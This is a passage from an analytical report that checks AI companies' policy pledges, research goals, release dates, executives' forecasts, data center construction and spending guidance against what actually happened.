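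| Position | Cost of keeping it | Change of leadership or market | Room for exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | High at first, then falling | Team's leaders left; chips were scarce | Unclear how to count the 20% | Apparently dropped |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control, capped profits | High | Need for capital soared | "Control" open to interpretation | Done in part |
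| Google: no weapons | Low at first, then rising | Defense market grew | Few | Withdrawn after almost seven years |
| OpenAI: no military use | Low at first, then rising | Defense market grew | Few | Narrowed, then military contracts |
| Meta: open weights | Rising | New AI chief; weak reception of Llama 4 | Stated openly | Changed course |
| Anthropic: two military bans | High in dollars, small as a share of revenue | Customer changed its terms; same chief executive | The weapons ban may end when AI is more reliable | Held |
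| Anthropic: trust picks most of the board | Moderate | Stock market listing | Some | Done |

The financial cost of keeping a position explains much of the pattern. Google and OpenAI gave up their military bans as defense work became more attractive, and Meta reconsidered open weights as its models became more expensive. Anthropic is the exception, but its loss looks smaller relative to its total revenue, and publicly giving in to an ultimatum would have hurt its standing with staff and customers.

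New leadership mattered less than expected. Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it published its list and when it removed it, and Altman ran OpenAI throughout. Both changed their minds when the market changed. Some shifts did coincide with changes in personnel. The superalignment promise collapsed as its champions left, and Meta's shift followed the arrival of a new AI chief.

Strict wording didn't stop Google from deleting its ban on weapons either, though the ban was among the clearest of these statements. Because the wording was clear, Google had to withdraw the ban publicly. OpenAI never had to withdraw its 20% promise, because nobody outside the company could calculate the amount.

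The three features may matter less than whether the company needed anyone else's permission to change its position. Google and OpenAI could end their military bans by editing a web page. But OpenAI could not end nonprofit control without satisfying two attorneys general, and Anthropic wrote its trust's powers into its share structure. These arrangements made the positions harder to reverse, and both survived at least in part. Anthropic's military bans had no such protection. The Pentagon would have agreed to remove them, so they lasted only because Anthropic refused.

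## Research goals, release dates and executives' forecasts

A company can keep a policy by leaving it alone, as Anthropic did with its military bans, but to meet a technical goal with a deadline, it has to make something work in time. Outsiders can easily check whether it met the goal, but only if the company said in advance what would count as success.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman and Pachocki announced the research intern goal on a livestream on October 28, 2025, but their statements and the news coverage conveyed three different levels of confidence. Altman said on the livestream that an intern-level assistant by September 2026 was "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information took Pachocki to be making a "very specific prediction" that OpenAI would have one by then. Altman was most cautious in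 a post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg (2025), where he warned that the company might fail to reach the goal.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had reorganized its research around building an AI researcher, according to AI Productivity, which cites MIT Technology Review. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. On September 6, 2026, more than three weeks early, OpenAI reported that it had reached the goal.

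The figure in OpenAI's report that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, as of mid-August. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run, including agents that other agents start, and divides the total by eight. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours has used 3.1 agent-workdays, whether or not the agents find anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output", but it measures only running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains the difference between running time and output, and notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

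The ratio also rose very fast. Before June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The company expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the agents.

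### What counted as an intern

Altman's post gave a date and an amount of hardware ("hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that run AI models), but it did not define "intern". OpenAI defined the term only when it reported success. Other definitions would have been just as natural in October 2025, and they lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI succeeded.

| Possible test | Evidence by September 2026 | Result |
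|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition: does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of them lasting days | OpenAI's own measurements | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Usually needs no help with tasks of four to eight hours | People stepped in during more than half of the successful ones over six months | Not met over that period |
| Is more useful than a human intern | Brown's preference for GPT-5.6 | One employee's opinion |
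| Runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | OpenAI reported agent use in hours and dollars | Outsiders cannot tell |

The second test may be too strict, and the six-month figure mixes older models with newer ones. But the figure only covers tasks that take up to one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks of several days, which are presumably harder. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those choices are reasonable for a first attempt at measurement, but they mean that an outsider cannot tell how close the company came to missing its goal.

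Gear Live (2026) also criticized this self-grading. A forecaster can allow for it by estimating the chance that OpenAI would announce success separately from the chance that agents would do several days of research without help. The first was always fairly high, because OpenAI could choose the definition of success. The second was lower, and OpenAI's report does not show that agents can do this.

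OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is still pending, and sources describe it differently. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision. Kahn expects one that can set its own research questions with less human input, and AI Productivity calls it fully autonomous. To score the goal fairly, evaluators would need to choose a test now. One possible test is how much of the agents' output is planning, a share OpenAI says is still minimal. If that is still true in March 2028, it will be hard to call the system a researcher.

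OpenAI could miss the 2028 date even if it had the ability to meet it. The company says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough, and Pachocki wrote in September that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### An outside check at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine a similar claim about itself, using non-public data on how much AI is speeding up the company's research and a private version of its August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

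The disagreement is useful to a forecaster, but readers can't fully examine the reasons for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's headline finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, though METR has much less to gain from a flattering result than Anthropic does.

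### Release dates

Checking whether a release date was met requires no such judgment, because anyone can see whether a model is available. The table compares ten announcements by developers or their executives with what happened afterward.

| Model | Announced timing | Actual release | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | December 2023: early in 2024 | February 8, 2024 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 2024: later that year | November 4, 2024 | None |
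| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024: later that year | Never | Dropped |
| xAI's Grok 3 | July 2024: end of the year | February 17, 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | December 2024: around the end of January | January 31, 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024: shortly after o3-mini | April 16, 2025 | Came 11 weeks after o3-mini |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | March 2025: in the coming months | August 5, 2025 | None by that wording, despite two postponements |
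| xAI's Grok 3.5 | April 2025: the next week | Never | Dropped |
| xAI's Grok 4 | June 2025: just after July 4 | July 9, 2025 | None |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights) | October 2026: by November 4 | By December 3, 2026 | At most 29 days |

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded the most recent of these promises, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) listed the model as downloadable on December 3, so Moonshot had kept its promise by then, either on time or up to four weeks late.

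Ten well-known cases cannot give a reliable fulfillment rate, but they suggest how large the errors are. Models that came out late were only weeks late, probably because most developers announce a date when they have already trained the model or are about to. However, xAI never released Grok 3.5, even though Elon Musk, who runs the company, had said it was a week away.

Whether a release forecast proves right can depend on whether it names a specific model. Anthropic skipped Claude 3.5 Opus but released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and xAI skipped Grok 3.5 and went straight to Grok 4. A forecast of "a better Grok by midsummer" would have been nearly right, even though one that named Grok 3.5 would have been wrong.

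Companies also sometimes hold back models they could release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Forecasters now need to allow more for such decisions than they did in 2024.

### Amodei on code written by AI

Executives also forecast what AI will be able to do, without naming a product. In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that people often misquote the twelve-month statement as a firm forecast.

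Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that the predicted change had not happened across the industry in 2025. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its code at about 25% in late 2024, and Microsoft put its own at about 30% in mid-2025.

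Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged the forecast more favorably a year after it was made, suggesting that AI may well have generated 90% of all lines of code written that day. Both judgments could be correct, because AI produces huge amounts of code that people run once and throw away. That code would count toward AI's share of all lines written but not toward its share in Google's products.

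The most charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. The figures for the company come from several people and do not rise steadily over time.

| Date | Speaker | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, then "on many teams" |
| October 2025 | Outside estimate | About 50% of the lines merged into shared code |
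| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 80% of production code |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | 90% |

Redwood Research based its outside estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. It thought the share might be close to 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run only once. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's figure. That figure was well above the one Anthropic gave five months later, which Stan (2026) reports in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. The latest figure comes from Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

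Differences in what people counted may explain some of the disagreement, but executives still gave higher shares in spoken or casual remarks than the company did in its later figures. The later figures therefore support Redwood Research's recommendation to trust precise statements in Anthropic's technical documents over Amodei's offhand remarks. Redwood's reason is that the company has more ways to catch errors in a formal document.

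By its own figures, Anthropic reached 90% between June and November 2026. This had been forecast to take three to six months but took 15 to 20. Redwood Research, which criticized the forecast, had expected it to take 9 to 15 months on a reasonable definition, which was probably also slightly too optimistic.

Amodei therefore predicted his own company's direction correctly but got the timing wrong. His forecast also suggested a bigger change than the one that followed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but METR found that the company was developing AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two comparisons start from different periods, but the gap is large enough to show that the amount of code shipped is a poor measure of progress.

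Other executives' forecasts have been harder to check. In April 2025 Zuckerberg said that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project, "probably" within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Because he hedged twice and was describing a single internal project, only Meta could say whether he was right.

### Whose forecasts came closest

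Two attempts to score a wider set of forecasts seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks each forecast as a hit or a miss. It had settled five by August 2026, and the only hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

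In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it the most.

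| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| The AI 2027 scenario | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
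| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

The revenue figures are annualized, which means they project the current rate over a full year. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most other forecasters on the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on that panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An early success does not prove the 60% estimate wrong, but Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

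Todd attributes most of the errors to a speedup in AI progress in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, and forecasts that assumed a pace between the old and new trends were too low.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests. Their only bad miss was on a test of cybersecurity skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. They were forecasting no more than about a year ahead, which probably helped.

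The leaders may also have forecast well partly because progress was fast in this period. People who always expect fast progress look best at such times, whether or not they know anything that others don't. Todd's comparison also leans toward benchmarks and revenue, both of which have grown quickly. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on jobs and economic growth by now, so optimism about the technology did not help anyone predict how quickly the economy would change.

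### Right direction, wrong date

Todd and AI Forecast Ledger disagree mainly because they treat lateness differently. Under hit-or-miss scoring, a forecast that comes true two months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd suggests that anyone who had read leaders' six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Amodei's forecast about code fits that range only loosely, even when applied to Anthropic alone, because it took 15 to 20 months to come true there.

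Scoring the pace of progress keeps more of the information. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario of very rapid AI development in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, progress forecast to take 12 months takes 16. By the same measure, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose at 30% to 40% of the pace Amodei predicted, even using the later end of his range.

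Calling every overdue forecast "late" can be too generous, because it assumes that the event will eventually happen and so never counts a forecast as simply wrong. The fourth miss in AI Forecast Ledger is a forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five years after that date, hospitals still employ them. It is safer to record an overdue forecast as a miss and change the entry if the event happens.

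A government deciding whether to prepare for AI that does most programming would have been right to take Amodei's 2025 forecast seriously, but a software company that stopped hiring engineers that September would have acted too soon. The risk of acting too soon grows with the length of the forecast. If OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher in 2028 slipped by the same proportions as Todd's six-month forecasts, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. That five-year range is too wide to plan around, and Todd offers his rule only for short forecasts.

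## Data centers and spending: announcements against construction records

Larger AI models need larger data centers, which companies announce years before any chips run in them. Outsiders can check these plans better than most other stated intentions, because satellites can photograph building sites and developers have to file documents with local governments.

### From announcement to power

The research group Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units also help show how much power the computers can use, because the chips turn electricity into heat that the building must remove. Epoch AI multiplies the number of units by the estimated capacity of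 each, then allows for heat from other equipment. For a Google site in Nebraska, this gave almost exactly the cooling capacity listed in a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 500 megawatts means the real figure is probably between about 360 and 700.

News reports often mix up two measures of a data center's power. IT power is what the computers can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and lighting, and Epoch AI usually assumes it is 20% to 40% higher. A building with 100 MW of IT power may therefore be listed elsewhere as 140 MW.

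| Stage | What outsiders can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release | The developer may have no land, power, money or customer |
| Land and power | Property records, utility and pipeline agreements | Officials may refuse permits or rights of way |
| Permits | Air and building permits, planned completion dates | The developer may change the plan or run short of money |
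| Construction | Images of cleared land, steel and roofs | Workers or equipment may be scarce |
| Equipment | Images of cooling units, generators and substations | Installation and testing may take longer than planned |
| Operation | Company statements, heat images from drones | Power or cooling may fail |

Companies also define completion differently. A developer may count a building as delivered once the tenant takes it over, but the tenant still has to install and test the computers. Epoch AI allows six months for this at one of OpenAI's Texas sites.

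### Stargate without its joint venture

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They described it as a new company that would invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not completed any data center deals and had cut its near-term goal to one small site by the end of the year.

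OpenAI instead made separate deals with its partners under the Stargate name. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. In September the partners named five more sites, bringing the plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. The company that was supposed to carry out the plan stalled, but much of the construction went ahead without it, so a forecaster who took the Journal's report as a sign that the data centers would not be built would have been wrong.

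Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said in September 2025 that it was on track to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI did not say what "securing" meant. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at seven American sites with just over 9 GW of planned capacity. OpenAI missed the target if "securing" meant having sites under development, but may have met it if signed agreements were enough.

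| Site | Planned total power | Work began | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 or after |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | December 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Late 2028 |
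| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Unknown |

These completion dates are mostly Epoch AI's projections, because the Stargate partners do not publish full timelines. Five of the seven sites would finish within weeks or months of the announcement's fourth anniversary, so there is little room for delay.

The spending is harder to check. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the seven sites would cost less than $300 billion. On-site power plants at some of them would add to this, and the companies' totals may include expenses that Epoch AI leaves out. Even so, reaching $500 billion would probably take more sites. OpenAI has since announced that it is leasing a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s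 SB Energy*). The campus's planned capacity exceeds that of the seven earlier sites combined, so counting it as part of Stargate would more than double the project's planned capacity.

### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is the most advanced site, partly because workers began clearing the land in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. The developer, Crusoe, had also applied before the event for a permit to build a gas power plant. People who already followed the site therefore learned very little from the announcement about whether Abilene would open.

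Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene quickly, but an outside estimate overstated progress on the next two. On April 17, 2026, the first version of the Epoch AI report put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, partly because four of the eight buildings looked complete in March satellite images. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT power of only two buildings, so not all the computers in the four buildings were running. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate to about 0.3 GW of total power and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings back four months, according to its *Changelog*.

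The newest entry, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, lists the site at its full planned size, with 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW in total. The evidence for three-quarters of this is strong, because Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated the opening dates from building 3's progress, because building 8 looked in March roughly as building 3 had the previous September. It assumed that building 3 opened seven months after that September, but the same entry dates the opening to late May, eight months later. If building 8 also took eight months, it would open in late November instead of at the start of the month.

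If the estimate is right, Stargate has about an eighth of the capacity planned for its seven sites, nearly two years into a four-year program. The first site is also late by some measures. Permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for buildings 3 and 4. Epoch AI thinks they began operating in late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that they were still not online in June. Either way, the buildings were only months late, and Oracle's September statement shows that they opened.

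OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. It had been discussing the increase since mid-2025, but disagreements over financing and its changing demand forecasts ended the talks, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback* (2026). Winter weather had also damaged the cooling systems and taken the site offline for several days. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900 MW site. Forecasters should therefore have lowered their estimates of OpenAI's computing power by the size of the expansion, but hardly needed to change their estimates of total American capacity.

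### "On schedule" at the other sites

In April 2026 the satellite data company SynMax estimated that OpenAI's Shackelford County site would probably miss its 2026 date. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all denied that their Texas sites were late. OpenAI called its building program "on schedule", according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026).

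The disagreement is partly about what was due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the whole 1.4 GW campus as due then, but the developer, Vantage, had given that date only for handing over the first of ten buildings. Images from April showed steel going up on three buildings, which put the project far behind schedule for the whole campus but close to Vantage's schedule for the first building.

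State filings support a shorter delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that the filings put the first building's completion in February 2027, and Epoch AI expects it to be fully operational that August. SynMax had also thought 2027 more realistic than 2026. OpenAI may be on schedule by a private timetable, but outsiders can't see it.

SB Energy said that the Milam County data center would be one of the fastest of its kind ever delivered, and OpenAI had suggested that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* listed no power at the Milam site, where the first building was due by October. Earlier projects took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which suggests that the whole site could be ready around the start of 2028. Epoch AI instead estimated the end of 2028, because projects are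 more likely to run late than early and its record of past projects is still short.

Permits were the main obstacle in New Mexico. The developers planned two gas power plants, each with emissions just under the threshold for stricter rules. State officials doubted that the plants could stay under that threshold, received about 7,000 public comments and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less, but these needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. In March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land, but the pipeline company replied that no workable alternative existed.

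The data center was due to start operating in late 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects a large operating site by the end of 2028. This is the kind of institutional friction that Pressman and Wildavsky described. The developers had a customer and kept trying, as Bowen predicted in a reply to Pressman and Wildavsky, but each new attempt took more time.

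### How many projects run late

Stargate is a single, unusually large program. The most widely quoted figures on data centers in general come from Sightline Climate, a company that sells energy data. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that the firm was tracking 777 projects larger than 50 MW, announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. Developers had scheduled about 140 of these, totaling at least 16 GW, to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction in February. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, though such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

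Sightline Climate also reviewed 110 projects due in 2025 and found that 26% were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) adds that developers of another 10% quietly changed their target dates. Judged by their original dates, those projects would raise the late share to 36%, but someone checking only the current dates on developers' websites would count them as on time. Sightline Climate's own announcement (2026) gives the 26% as a share of capacity instead of projects. The two shares would match only if late projects were of average size.

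Sightline Climate predicted from this record that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. Its construction figures would support a more pessimistic forecast. The prediction implies that 8 to 11 of the 16 GW would open on time, so at least 3 GW would have to come from projects that had shown no sign of construction in February. The firm either expected some very fast building or suspected that its data had missed work already in progress.

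Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports only nine cancellations in the database, about 1% of its 777 projects, and says that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record. The true cancellation rate is probably much higher, because developers often drop a site without saying so and most of the projects had not reached their opening dates.

In April, using a stricter definition of lateness, SynMax estimated that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. It compares a site's physical progress with the date the company gave investors or the date listed in an industry database. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) also found several projects ahead of public expectations. SynMax was more worried about late 2027, because developers had moved about 4.5 GW to that period and many of the sites due then still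 had no cleared land. By comparison, half of the projects originally due in late 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead.

### Which projects belong in the count

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells a rival dataset, object that Sightline Climate's figures omit a lot of construction. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves in the United States, excluding anything other developers were building for them. They also say that most of the "delayed" projects were never serious plans for 2026.

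Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Another company planned to start a 400 MW campus in early 2026 while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW site in Texas with only 50 MW due in 2026, but some databases list the full 1.2 GW for that year.

An invented example shows how much the choice of projects matters. It starts with Sightline Climate's 16 GW, of which 5 GW is under construction. Suppose another 5 GW has land, power and permits, and the remaining 6 GW has only been announced. By the end of the year, 4.5 GW of the first group has opened, 2.5 GW of the second and none of the third. The last row adds 8 GW of construction that the database missed, of which 7.2 GW opens on time.

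| Projects counted | Due | Opened on time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 GW in the database | 16 GW | 7 GW | 56% |
| Only those with land, power and permits | 10 GW | 7 GW | 30% |
| Only those under construction | 5 GW | 4.5 GW | 10% |
| The database plus the missed projects | 24 GW | 14.2 GW | 41% |

Which row to use depends on what the forecaster is predicting. For a press release from an unknown developer, the closest comparison is the 6 GW that had only an announcement, and none of it opened. An analyst estimating how much computing power the country will have needs the last row, which includes projects that got little publicity.

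Dropping speculative projects can also hide failures. If an analyst decides that a project was never serious only after it is late, the remaining projects will always appear to be on schedule. Projects therefore have to be sorted before anyone knows which will be late, and a test from SemiAnalysis makes this possible. It treats a project as past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits.

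SemiAnalysis has not yet shown that its forecast for 2026 is right. Its estimate of what the large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of the year changed by only about 1% in six months, but that doesn't make the estimate accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count as a success their prediction that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. They wrote that in June, when the prediction matched CoreWeave's guidance but the end of the year was still six months away.

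Repetition has made the pessimistic figures look better supported than they are. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW, but attributed them to a firm called Currence. These were February's numbers, so they do not confirm Sightline Climate's estimate or show that nothing had changed by the summer. Other counts cover different things. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction, and that a separate count found 33% of 241 GW in active development. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites 6 GW under construction in the main North American markets at the end of 2025, which probably leaves out remote sites such as Abilene.

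### Spending guidance has been too low

Announced data centers tend to be finished late, but the largest technology companies have spent more than they said they would. The table compares their guidance with the spending they later reported to investors, in billions of dollars. Errors are measured from the midpoint of each guidance range.

| Company and year | Guidance at start of year | Guidance in October | Reported | Error at start of year | Error in October |
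|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–37 | 38–40 | 39.2 | +17% | +1% |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72.2 | +16% | +2% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 91–93 | 91.4 | +22% | −1% |
| Amazon, 2025 | About 105 | About 125 | About 128 | +22% | +2% |

Amazon's first figure is inferred from the company's statement in February 2025 that the $26.3 billion it spent in the previous quarter was a reasonable guide to its rate of spending for the year.

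Some guidance is too vague to score this way. In January 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said only that its spending would be "notably larger" than in 2023. Spending rose 63%, from $32.3 billion to $52.5 billion, so the statement was true but nearly useless for estimating the amount. Microsoft gives its firmest numbers one quarter at a time. In July 2025 it expected to spend more than $30 billion that quarter, and it spent $34.9 billion.

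Final figures for 2026 will come out early in 2027, but the pattern has continued at Meta. Its guidance rose from $115 billion to $135 billion at the start of the year to $135 billion to $145 billion by October, a 12% increase in the midpoint. The simplest adjustment for a forecaster is to add 15% to 20% to guidance from the start of the year and almost nothing to guidance from October.

That adjustment would fail in a downturn. Meta began 2023 expecting to spend $30 billion to $33 billion and spent about $28 billion because it was cutting costs. Every error since then has been an underestimate, because the companies kept deciding to build more. Guidance reflects a company's plans on the day it is published, so a forecaster has to judge separately whether those plans will grow.

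Companies can overspend while their buildings run late because they control their budgets much more directly than they control permits or power lines. Chips and the equipment around them account for about two-thirds of the cost of a data center in Epoch AI's model, so a company can spend heavily before it has finished the buildings that will hold them. Spending can also rise without adding computing power when a project includes its own gas plants. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, against a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for a building that uses the grid.

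### What the finished projects had in place

The individual cases suggest which evidence should raise a forecast for a particular site.

| Project | Already in place | Missing or untested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 1 and 2 | Land, permit for a power plant, construction crews | Crusoe had never built at this scale | Open in about 16 and 19 months from land clearing |
| Abilene expansion | A site next to a working data center | Agreed financing, steady demand from OpenAI | Dropped by OpenAI; Microsoft took over |
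| New Mexico | Customer and developer | Air permits, gas pipeline | Late by about two years or more |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Customer and a fast building design | Experienced developer, smooth equipment deliveries | About 25 MW of a planned 100 MW by the end of 2025 |
| Amazon, Indiana | Grid power and an experienced owner | Little by comparison | Passed 1 GW in March 2026 |
| Data City, Texas | Announcement | Nearly everything else | No visible work by June 2026 |

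Access to power accounts for more of the difference than any other factor. OpenAI's partners chose to build their own power plants because a grid connection can take years, and this helped Crusoe open its first buildings at Abilene in record time. But Amazon's grid-powered site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 1 GW when Abilene still had about 0.2 GW of IT power. Grid power is faster only for developers that already have a connection or a firm date for one. In February 2026, a quarter of the projects due that year had not disclosed how they would get electricity.

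Requests for power are weak evidence of what will be built because they cost little to make. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering more than 410 GW of requests from large users, mostly data centers, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of this as phantom demand. New filings slowed after Texas began requiring developers to prove they controlled their sites and charging at least $100,000 for a study. This fits the theory of costly signals, since the fee is small for a serious developer but discouraged people with only a vague plan.

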